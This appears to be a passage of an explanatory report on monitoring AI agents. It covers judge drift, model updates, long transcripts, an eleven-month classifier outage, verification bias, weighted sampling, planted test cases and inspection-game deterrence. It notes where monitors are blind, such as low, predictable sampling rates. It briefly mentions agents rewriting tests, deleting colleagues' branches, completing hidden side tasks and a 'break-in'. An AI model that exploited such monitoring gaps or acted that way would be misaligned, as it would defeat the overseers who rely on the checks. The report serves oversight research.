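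These obligations don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation that it published on 24 July 2026 and that took effect three days later, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* by the law firm Cooley. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. This group includes AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure. High-risk AI built into products has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. A coding agent that repairs a billing program would probably fall outside both groups.

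Where Article 14 applies, a company might try to meet the requirement on automation bias by warning its staff about the bias. Skitka's second experiment suggests that the warned staff would follow fewer wrong recommendations but miss just as many problems that the system didn't flag.

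## How monitors degrade, and why sampling delays the discovery

A monitor for AI agents can start to miss more misbehaviour after its operator has tested it, a problem known as detector degradation. The traffic may change, so that the monitor receives cases unlike those in the test. Someone may change the monitor's model or instructions. The transcripts may grow longer, or the monitor may stop running. Until the operator finds out, every calculation that uses the old recall figure is wrong, and the operator takes longer to find out when sampling less.

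### When the traffic changes

A monitor can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied this in language models used as judges to score another AI system's output. They call it judge drift when a fixed judge agrees less with human raters because the cases it scores have changed.

Their judges scored e-commerce chatbot conversations in German and English, and the researchers measured how far each score was from the average human rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Each run had 500 conversation turns. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated turns. They also had a language model revise the judge's instructions at intervals, using the human ratings so far. One method of revision, which rewrote only the scoring criteria, gave these median results on one type of stream:

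| Turns | Average error | Compared with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| 215–265, just after it | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| 266–417, after the next revision | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| 418–500, after the last revision | 0.52 | 25% lower |

Based on the two columns, the original instructions' error appears to have fallen from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 when the mix changed, so the loss seems to come from the revisions, which had fitted the judge closely to the earlier conversations. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this likely but didn't test it. An operator who keeps adjusting a monitor to recent traffic may therefore improve its test results but make it perform worse on anything new.

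Revising the instructions as soon as the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4 reduced the error over the whole run to 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But the experiment supplied a human rating for every turn immediately, and real operators can collect far fewer. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Netflix that checks short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. Netflix generated hundreds of thousands of these texts a week during its tests, and people rated about 300. If agreement between the judge and the raters falls too far, the system revises the judge's instructions and a person reviews the revision. At 300,000 texts a week, 20 human ratings would be spread over 20,000 texts.

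Neither study measured recall on agents. The nearest equivalent at the billing firm would be giving its agent access to the payment system after testing the monitor only on code edits and shell commands.

### When someone changes the monitor

Many monitors run on a model that another company hosts and can update without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how such a change affected the scores given to about 1,500 assistant responses and 1,500 summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the old model to score more strictly had a larger effect. The average overall score for summaries fell by 0.23, and only 26% of summaries kept the same overall score.

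A judge that becomes more generous is more dangerous for an operator than one that becomes stricter, because it produces fewer flags, which looks like better behaviour. If the judge becomes stricter, somebody will probably investigate the extra flags.

Deliberately improving a monitor can also make its flag counts misleading. Anthropic replaced a prompt monitor that answered immediately with one that reasons first, and the share of ordinary internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. The new monitor was mostly better at detection, but anyone who only counted flags might have concluded that the agents were misbehaving three times as often. On 69 test runs in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden side task, detection rose from 70% to 93%. On seven real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour, the old monitor caught six and the new one caught five, a difference that could easily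 be chance.

Anthropic could make this comparison because it ran the same tests on both versions. But it regularly updates the second-stage filters, which discard most flags, without measuring how the updates affect recall. Its finding that the filter kept four of five staged attacks therefore applies only to the version it tested.

### When transcripts grow longer

As agents take on longer tasks, a monitor tested on last year's transcripts may have to find one bad action in a much longer record. Only some monitors can still do this reliably.

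Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested seven language models as monitors for a service that several customers share. Each monitor had to decide whether a reply contained another customer's data. A single run gave no clue, because both customers' data looked equally plausible. Xu therefore gave the monitors two runs of the same request that differed only in the other customer's data, and told them to block the reply if its content changed. Xu then lengthened the sessions from 2 turns to 64 by adding unrelated work.

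Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved, so guessing scores 50%. The average over all seven monitors declined smoothly as sessions got longer, but no monitor followed that pattern. Five held steady or improved by up to nine points. The other two went from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than guessing on long ones, a drop of up to 39 points that nothing in their short-session results predicted.

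The sessions were synthetic, comparing two runs is an unusual task for a monitor, and the models are well behind today's best. The result still shows why an average over several monitors, or a test on short transcripts, can't replace a test of the operator's own monitor on transcripts as long as those it will receive.

Anthropic tested its prompt monitor in April 2026 by adding long stretches of harmless text to transcripts that contained misbehaviour. The table shows the share the monitor detected.

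| Test | Monitor that answers immediately | Monitor that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test set, 200,000 tokens added before | 81% | 87% |
| Internal test set, 400,000 tokens added before | 77% | 87% |
| Hard benchmark cases, nothing added | 90% | 87% |
| Hard benchmark cases, 200,000 tokens added before | 68% | 63% |
| Hard benchmark cases, 200,000 added before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

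Length may still harm the newer monitor, despite its steady 87% in the first two rows. Anthropic published no figure for the internal set without added text, so the monitor may already have lost accuracy by 200,000 tokens. On the hard benchmark cases, the same monitor lost 24 percentage points between no added text and 200,000 tokens, although the benchmark has only 20 cases, each run three times.

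Anthropic points out that the last row is less like its real setup, because its monitor runs many times during a transcript and can usually read a bad action before much else follows it. With a sampling rate of s, the next check comes after 1/s steps on average, which is four steps at Anthropic's 25% rate and 500 at its 0.2% rate. Sparse sampling therefore makes a check less likely, and can also leave the bad action in the middle of a long transcript by the time a check happens.

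### Eleven months without a working classifier

A monitor that has stopped running detects no misbehaviour, but its log can look the same as that of a working monitor that has found none. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags. These classifiers screen for misuse by people, not misbehaviour by agents, but a wrong setting could disable either kind of monitor.

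When nothing is sampled, an absence of alerts is equally likely whether or not misbehaviour occurs, so eleven months without alerts gave Anthropic no information about what the contractors were doing. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, the company published a risk report that didn't consider these platforms and rated the risk from its models "very low". It has since raised that rating to "low".

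Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the testers' transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

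The review also suggests how Anthropic could have noticed the problem earlier. Anthropic's own teams and testers accounted for 1,135 transcripts, or about 100 a month. A working classifier would have flagged many of them, so an empty log was a sign that something was wrong.

An operator can turn this into a routine check, because even false alarms show that a monitor is running. If a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.1% of actions are misbehaviour, it flags about 1.1% of the actions it checks. A working monitor then has only about a 5% chance of raising no flag in 275 checks. At a sampling rate of 10%, those checks span 2,750 actions, or about 14 tasks like the invoice one. For this check, the operator only needs to know how many actions should have reached the monitor.

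### How long a fall in recall can stay hidden

A partial loss of recall is much harder to notice. Suppose the same monitor's recall falls from 90% to 60%. If 0.1% of actions are bad, 10,000 checked actions contain ten bad ones on average, and the monitor now catches six of them instead of nine. Its total flags fall from about 109 to 106, but chance alone moves the count by about ten either way. The change would show up reliably in the flag count only after more than 700,000 checked actions.

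Counting only confirmed catches removes most of this noise. But the number of catches depends on the base rate times the recall, p × r, so a drop from nine to six could mean that the monitor got worse or that the agent misbehaved less.

To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to read every action the monitor checked, including those it passed. On average, 1,000 fully reviewed actions include only one bad case. A single miss proves little, because even a monitor with 90% recall misses one bad case in ten. A workable rule would be to wait for 13 bad cases and raise an alarm if the monitor missed at least four. A monitor with 90% recall would set off this alarm about 3% of the time, and one with 60% recall about 83% of the time.

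Thirteen bad cases take about 13,000 reviewed actions. If the reviewer reads only the sampled actions, the wait grows in proportion to 1/s:

| Sampling rate | Actions the agent takes in the meantime | Time at 100 invoice tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,000 | under a week |
| 25% | 52,000 | 2.6 weeks |
| 10% | 130,000 | 6.5 weeks |
| 0.2% | 6.5 million | about 6 years |

The reviewer reads the same 13,000 actions in every row, so sampling delays the discovery without reducing the reviewer's work. Few firms would review that many. Netflix's 300 ratings a week are more useful than they would be here because failures are common in its traffic. Its judge still rejected almost a quarter of the texts after up to three rewrites. If only one text in 1,000 were bad, finding 13 bad ones at 300 ratings a week would take about 43 weeks.

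In the meantime, the operator overestimates what a clean record proves, because the true upper limit on the base rate is 1.5 times the calculated one.

### Tests that stay valid however often the operator looks

An operator won't want to wait for a set number of cases before looking at the results. But an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the operator looks once, at a time fixed in advance. Each extra look is another chance for a random fluctuation to cause a false alarm.

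Li repeated a standard test on the most recent results each time a new one arrived, which Li describes as the usual practice in the industry. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm on 75% of the assistant-response streams and 67% of the summary streams.

An e-process avoids this problem. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the monitor has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. While the monitor is unchanged, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

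For the monitor whose recall may have fallen from 90% to 60%, the gambler multiplies the money after each known bad case by the probability of the result at 60% divided by its probability at 90%:

- If the monitor missed the case, multiply by 0.4/0.1 = 4.
- If it caught the case, multiply by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3.

At a recall of 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1/20. The operator can therefore raise an alarm at 20 dollars and keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even when checking the total daily for years. If the monitor missed two cases, caught one and missed another, the money would go from 1 dollar to 4, 16, 10.7 and then 42.7 dollars, and the alarm would sound at the fourth case.

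If recall has fallen to 60%, this alarm takes about a dozen bad cases on average to go off. An e-process therefore lets the operator check the results at any time but doesn't shorten the wait by much. It can also take longer if the monitor works well for months before it degrades, because the gambler will have lost most of the dollar by then and has to win it back. Li's version reduces this problem by basing each bet on earlier results and betting little or nothing when they show no sign of a change.

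### Telling a changed monitor from a changed agent

Li's main proposal addresses the ambiguity in p × r. Before monitoring starts, people label a set of cases, which Li calls anchors. During monitoring, the current judge repeatedly rescores them. The cases and their human labels don't change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

Li tested this on a system in which a cheap judge scored every item and an expensive one scored a random 30%. One e-process watched these scores for a fall in the quality of the system's output. A second one watched the fixed cases. After every fifth item, the expensive judge scored one of 200 fixed cases, chosen at random. The process then multiplied its money by:

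e = 1 + λ(g₀ − g)

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, g₀ is the average gap when monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet. The money grows if the judge has become stricter. In a second process with the bet reversed, it grows if the judge has become more generous. Five rating scales and two directions made ten such processes, and Li set the alarm for each at 100 dollars to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

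The operator then compares when the two alarms go off. If the fixed-case alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the quality alarm (the guard window), the operator concludes that the judge changed. If only the quality alarm has gone off by the end of that window, the operator concludes that the system changed.

Each test stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times. The method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. In two of the assistant-response runs, the alarm probably came before the switch, since Li elsewhere gives a detection rate of 97%. The typical delay was about 500 items, during which the judge scored around 100 fixed cases. The method never attributed this switch to the system, but that was partly guaranteed because the new judge was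 more generous and the quality alarm responds only to lower scores.

The stricter instructions are a better test, since they make good output look worse. The table shows how often the method wrongly blamed the system, out of 120 runs for each kind of text:

| Guard window | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

A longer window gives the fixed cases more time to reveal the change but delays the verdict. In half of these runs, the system had also got worse, and Li still counts "the judge changed" as the right answer. An operator who gets that verdict therefore has to repair the judge and then check the system again.

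Too few fixed cases can be worse than none, because the operator gets a confident wrong answer. With 50 fixed cases, one scored after every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on assistant responses in which only the judge had changed. It also detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 4 of 60 runs.

The full method cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every item, or 68% to 71% on assistant responses with the 300-item window. The fixed cases account for 20 percentage points of that. A version that cost 21% missed most of the real falls in quality. These figures exclude the cost of human labelling.

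For rare misbehaviour, a fixed set has an advantage that Li's quality scores don't show. The operator can fill it with bad actions, so the wait for bad cases no longer depends on the base rate. If the monitor judged one known bad action after every five real ones, it would reach 13 bad cases after 65 real actions instead of 13,000. The operator should not take all of those cases from the monitor's past flags, because the monitor has already caught those.

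The fixed cases also can't reveal every kind of degradation. They don't change when the traffic does, so the monitor could keep its full score on them while missing a new kind of misbehaviour. If the cases are all short transcripts, they can't show whether the monitor has got worse at judging long ones. Li's method also sends the fixed cases to the judge separately from the live traffic. During Anthropic's outage, the classifiers could have passed a test like that, because only the connection between them and the contractors' conversations had failed.

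## How to sample and still know what was missed

An operator who examines only flagged actions can't tell how much misbehaviour went unflagged. To estimate that, someone also has to check a few of the unflagged actions and adjust the count for the small fraction checked.

### Why recall looks too high

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. A man usually has a prostate biopsy only if his blood test was abnormal, so doctors seldom learn about the cancers that the test missed. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that leaving out patients whose diagnosis was never verified can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy. This error is known as verification bias, and they also worked out a correction for it.

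Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. A gate selects 500 actions, including 60 of the bad ones, so its true recall is 60%. A reviewer who makes no mistakes reads all 500, plus a random 2% of the other 9,500. On average, those 190 sampled actions include 0.8 bad ones. Each sampled action represents 50, because the reviewer reads one in 50 of the actions the gate did not select.

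| | Counting only the checked actions | Counting each random check 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions the gate selected | 60 | 60 |
| Bad actions the gate dropped | 0.8 | 40 |
| Gate's recall | 99% | 60% |
| Gate's false positive rate | 70% | 4.4% |

The unweighted count makes the gate appear to catch almost all bad actions but select far too many acceptable ones. Both figures are wrong because the reviewer read every action the gate selected and hardly any that it dropped.

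*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical example. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. Weighting the results to represent all 500 patients lowers the estimated recall to 57%.

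### How much one extra find matters

The weighted estimate of 60% comes from the average number of finds. A real audit finds a whole number of bad actions, and the result depends heavily on which:

| Bad actions among the 190 random checks | Chance | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 55% |
| 2 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 29% or less |

No single audit of this size can produce the right estimate, and the most likely result is the most misleading. The weighted count of dropped bad actions is correct on average, but the recall calculated from it averages about 71%, because finding no bad actions in an audit raises the recall estimate more than finding two lowers it.

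An audit that finds no bad actions also looks more certain than it is. The usual margin-of-error formula adds a term for each bad action found, so it gives a margin of zero when the audit finds none among the dropped actions. The rule of three is a better guide. If 190 random checks find nothing, up to 1.6% of the dropped actions could still be bad, at 95% confidence. That is about 150 actions, and missing that many would put the gate's recall at 29%.

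Published medical studies have made this mistake. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of 435 women that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. In another study, the corrected results implied that a prostate test had missed no cancers among roughly 2,300 men with very low scores. Cronin and Vickers estimate that such a group would contain well over 100 cancers, based on a trial that took biopsies regardless of score.

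The main remedy is to check more of the dropped actions at random. If the reviewer read 20% of them instead of 2%, the audit would find eight bad ones on average, and the estimated recall would fall between 48% and 75% about 95% of the time. That takes 1,900 random checks, on top of the 500 actions the gate selected. In medicine, such checks mean unnecessary biopsies, which Cronin and Vickers consider a serious drawback. Reading an agent's old records costs money but injures nobody, so operators have less reason to avoid it.

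### Why every action needs a known chance of being checked

The weight of 50 is a case of a general rule that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. Let πᵢ be the probability that the reviewer checks action i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the action is bad and 0 if it isn't. The estimated number of bad actions is the sum, over the checked actions only, of:

yᵢ / πᵢ

If the reviewer checks a bad action, which happens with probability πᵢ, that action adds 1/πᵢ to the total. Otherwise it adds nothing. On average it therefore adds πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1, which is correct for a single bad action. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (De Waal and Scholtus, 2023) explains that the result mattered because it showed that a sample can give unbiased estimates even when some items are far more likely to be selected than others, provided that every item's probability is known and above zero.

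An action with no chance of being checked adds nothing to the estimated total, however bad it is, and no weighting can correct for that. A gate therefore has to send the reviewer a random share of the actions it would normally drop. Anthropic's extra sample of 0.02% of all internal traffic could have served this purpose, although at that rate each find would represent 5,000 exchanges, so the estimate would be very rough. But Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not applied the rate consistently, and nobody can calculate the weights without the actual sampling probabilities.

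The sampling probabilities also have to be the ones that applied when each action took place. Suppose a streak rule has the monitor check all of the first 1,000 actions and then a tenth of the next 9,000. It finds ten bad actions among the first 1,000 and two in the later sample. The unweighted rate is 12 in 1,900, or 0.63%. Counting each of the two later bad actions ten times, because only a tenth of actions were checked, gives an estimated 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. An operator can't make this correction without a log of the sampling rate for each action.

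The selection also has to be random. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that the medical correction assumes that whether a patient gets the definitive test may depend on the screening results, but not directly on whether the patient is ill. In their study of prostate screening, 221 of 403 men were negative on all three screening tests. Only one of the 221 had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged something suspicious on his scan. Any estimate of the cancers missed in that group would depend on one man who was not chosen at random. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to verify a random share of the negatives.

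The same error is easy to make with agents. Suppose reviewers read 190 of the 9,500 dropped actions, but pick ones that look odd, and find four bad ones. If they multiplied by 50 because they read one action in 50, they would estimate 200 missed bad actions when there were only 40, and would put the gate's recall at 23%. Bug reports and complaints have the same defect. They're worth investigating, but they can't be used to estimate how common a problem is.

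The recall estimate also relies on the reviewer judging correctly. If the reviewer recognised 90% of the bad actions the gate selected but only half of those it dropped, the average counts would give an estimated recall of about 73% when the true recall is 60%. Reviewers are likely to miss more of the dropped bad actions, because these tend to look harmless to people too.

Netflix guards against some of these problems when it audits the language model that judges its recommendation texts. Kong and colleagues describe how it samples texts each week from those the judge passed at once, those it passed after revision and those it rejected. At least three people rate each text, and the majority decides. The sample deliberately favours newer titles, so estimating the overall share of bad texts would require weighting the results.

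The audits also found failures that nobody had thought to define. Some texts met every criterion but still seemed confusing, and these failures didn't necessarily affect how often the judge and the raters agreed. An operator who read only flagged texts would have missed them.

### Putting more checks where the harm would be greater

Because the weights correct for unequal probabilities, an operator can check dangerous actions more often. The best rates depend on what the checks are for.

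To estimate total harm as precisely as possible from a fixed number of checks, the operator should make the chance of checking an action proportional to:

H × √p

H is the harm the action would do if it were bad, and p is the operator's guess at the chance that it is bad. Because of the square root, a kind of action 100 times less likely to be bad should still get a tenth as many checks per action.

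The billing firm's 20,000 actions consist of 9,000 that read or search files, 5,000 edits and 6,000 commands, web requests and uses of shared systems. Suppose the firm can afford 2,000 checks and makes these guesses:

| Kind of action | Chance of being bad | Harm if bad | Sampling rate | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | 0.01% | $1,000 | 0.7% | 60 |
| Edits | 1% | $1,000 | 6.7% | 334 |
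| Commands and shared systems | 1% | $4,000 | 26.8% | 1,606 |

If the guesses are right, the expected harm is about $291,000. An estimate of that harm would typically be off by about $59,000 using the rates in the table, compared with about $95,000 using a uniform 10% sample. A uniform sample would need around 4,500 checks to be as accurate as the rates in the table.

An operator who only wants to catch as much harm as possible should use all 2,000 checks on the most dangerous kind of action. If the reviewer recognises every bad action, that would catch 27% of the expected harm, compared with 23% for the rates in the table and 10% for the uniform sample. But the firm would never read an edit, so it would never find a rewritten test or learn how many there were. Catching four percentage points less of the expected harm is a fairly small sacrifice for that information.

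The weighted estimate is correct on average even if the firm's guesses are wrong. If edits turn out to be five times as dangerous as the firm thought, the estimate will only be less precise. But when sampling rates are very low, one find can change the estimate a lot. A single bad action among the 60 reads and searches would count as 150 bad actions and add $150,000. The firm could set a minimum rate for everything, such as 2%, which would limit any one find to a weight of 50.

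### Planting known bad cases

Random checks find few bad actions when misbehaviour is rare. An operator can still estimate how much is missed by planting bad cases in the review stream and counting how many the monitor or reviewer catches. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its recall on cases like those is probably between 78% and 97%.

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report it, and then learns that it was a test. Screeners in the European Union who fall below a minimum score have to retrain and pass an exam before they can go back to work.

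In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate the realism of 600 of these images from one European airport. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of planted threats. The raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some showed the threat in an impossible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The raters judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when the threat was inside a bag.

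Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. Unrealistic images can account for only part of the gap, because even if screeners caught all of them, they must have caught about 82% of the others. A larger error could come from the realistic-looking images, if real attackers hide things better than the software does.

Other figures suggest the gap can be very large. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. This doesn't contradict the 88%, because the airports and methods differed, but it shows how much a detection rate can depend on the test.

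Who runs the test may matter as well. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons to see whether its officers find them. Grover (2016) testified to the US Senate in *Aviation Security* that the TSA had hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and that officers at most of them did worse than when local TSA staff ran the tests. The TSA was still looking for the cause. Officers may have recognised their local colleagues, or the contractor's tests may have been harder.

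Seeded tests can also stop without anyone noticing. Grover found that a software incompatibility had kept image projection off on some new X-ray machines for long periods. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the TSA had no process for checking which airports had reported. An operator should therefore log how many tests it planted as well as how many the monitor caught.

For AI agents, what a seeded test measures depends on where the planted cases enter the system. If the billing firm plants 50 bad actions before sampling, only about five reach the monitor, and it flags about four. This tests the whole route, including the connection between the agent's traffic and the monitor, but so few cases give a poor estimate of recall. If the firm plants the 50 after sampling, the monitor receives all of them, which gives a usable estimate of recall. Both tests are worth doing.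 A planted command must not run, and the operator has to remove the planted cases from the record before estimating how often the agent misbehaves.

Planted cases may also keep human reviewers more alert, but only to similar things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes experiments in which people searched for rare objects. Frequently showing them one kind of tool helped them find a rarer tool, but showing them a water bottle in 44% of the images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting data leaks may therefore not help reviewers notice rewritten tests.

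The tests need to be replaced regularly because the people or models being tested learn to recognise them. According to the TSA's page on *Covert Testing*, once officers consistently spot its testers' methods, the testers start again with harder ones. With an automated monitor, the equivalent risk is that developers keep adjusting it until it passes the planted cases, so they should hold back some cases that they never use for adjustment.

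Even good seeded tests measure recall only on the kinds of misbehaviour somebody thought to plant. Random checks of unflagged actions find fewer cases but can reveal new kinds, as Netflix's audits did. An operator who can run only a few checks still needs some seeded tests and some random checks.

### Why checks should be unpredictable

Random selection makes the weighting possible, and it also matters if the agent, or a person using it, might respond to the chance of being caught. Game theorists call this an inspection game and began studying it in the 1960s in work on arms-control treaties.

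Suppose an actor gains b from misbehaving if nobody catches it and loses c if somebody does. With a sampling rate s and a recall r, the chance of being caught is sr, so the expected gain from misbehaving is:

(1 − sr)b − src

This is negative, and misbehaving doesn't pay, when:

s > b / (r(b + c))

The required sampling rate depends on the penalty and on the monitor's recall:

| Loss if caught, relative to gain if not | Recall 80% | Recall 13.6% |
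|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63% | No rate is high enough |
| 9 times as large | 12.5% | 74% |
| 99 times as large | 1.25% | 7.4% |

A large penalty can therefore make up for sparse checks, and to some extent for a poor monitor.

The calculation holds only if the actor can't predict which actions the operator will check. If the monitor read every tenth action, the average rate would be 10%, but an actor who knew the schedule would face no risk on the other nine. Deterrence depends on the lowest rate the actor can identify, not the average. If a company samples half its traffic at 25% and half at 0.2%, its average of 12.6% is just above the 12.5% in the table, but an actor would still gain by misbehaving in the half sampled at 0.2%.

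Keeping the overall rate secret is less important. If the actor expects the operator to check only when checking seems worthwhile, the two settle into a balance where the actor misbehaves just often enough that the expected harm prevented by a check equals its cost. If a check costs five cents and has 80% recall, and each misbehaviour does $1,000 of harm, the actor misbehaves in about one action in 16,000. A bigger penalty lets the operator check less often but doesn't reduce this figure. An operator does better by announcing a rate above the threshold and sticking to it, because the actor then has no reason to misbehave.

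All of this assumes an actor who knows roughly how likely detection is, compares gains with losses and cares about the penalty. That describes some people quite well, such as an employee deciding whether to run an agent without permission checks, but it doesn't explain much of what agents do wrong. An agent that deletes a colleague's branches because it misread "old branches" isn't weighing risks, so no penalty would deter it.

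It's also unclear what c would be for an AI agent. A company can end the task, retrain the model or withdraw it, but these consequences deter the agent only if it takes them into account when choosing what to do. Retraining can reduce misbehaviour without deterrence, by changing the model after each catch. The benefit then grows steadily with s × r, and there is no threshold above which misbehaviour stops. The threat of detection is therefore not a good reason to choose a low sampling rate for an agent.

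Unpredictable checks are worthwhile even if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on them. Agents often repeat a cycle of actions, such as editing a file, running the tests and reading the result. A monitor that checked every third action might read only test results. Random sampling gives each action in the cycle the same chance of being checked.

### What companies should publish about their monitoring

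Outsiders can't do any of these calculations unless companies publish the inputs. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take.

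GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic tested its filter on five staged attacks, but this doesn't fill the gap because researchers read only some of what the filter keeps.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The problem is closely related to verification bias. Suppose employees flag only the ten most blatant of 100 bad transcripts, and the monitor flags those ten and 40 of the other 90. The company can truthfully report that the monitor flagged everything employees flagged, although the monitor's recall is 50%.

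GovAI makes five recommendations. The last column gives invented figures for one company:

| What GovAI asks companies to do | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | Sampling rate | 25% |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Recall of the monitor and filters together | 72% |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | Recall of the human reviewers | 80% |
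| Report the time between an attack and its detection | How much harm could happen first | 9 days |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that might occur | Whether the two recall figures mean anything | – |

Multiplying the three percentages gives a 14% chance that an attack confined to a single output leads to action. If the monitor's recall were 90% and the company published only that figure, readers would think the chance was much higher.

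Anthropic already partly follows the first recommendation, since it has published sampling rates for several kinds of internal traffic. The fifth is probably the hardest. Airport screeners could say which images looked wrong because they see real bags all day, but nobody has a large collection of real attacks by misaligned AI to compare synthetic ones with. Companies could begin with their own incidents, such as the deleted branches and the mistaken job deletions, although accidents may not resemble deliberate attacks.

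The reports would be easier to judge if they also gave the number of synthetic attacks and the results of random checks on unflagged traffic. Catching nine attacks out of ten is much weaker evidence than catching 900 out of 1,000. The random checks matter because GovAI's five recommendations rely on synthetic attacks for every measure of recall, so a company could follow them all and still not know about a kind of misbehaviour it had never thought to simulate.

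### What the EU's logging rules would reveal

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties, like the Act's rules on human oversight, won't apply to stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. They won't cover many coding agents.

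An auditor could not necessarily tell from the logs how much a company had monitored. Article 12 concerns events that help identify risks and follow how the system is working, and it doesn't require a record of the monitor's sampling rate. To calculate coverage, an auditor would need to know which actions the agent took, the probability that each would be checked, which ones the monitor received and what it decided. A company could log every action its agent took without recording the other three.

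Six months may also be too short. The transcripts of Opus 4.6's January break-in were about seven months old when Anthropic found them, so a company that deleted its logs after the minimum period would have lost that evidence.

Some of the Act's duties have applied since August 2025. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. An incident report can show that monitoring missed something, but only after somebody notices the incident, and it doesn't show how much other traffic went unchecked.
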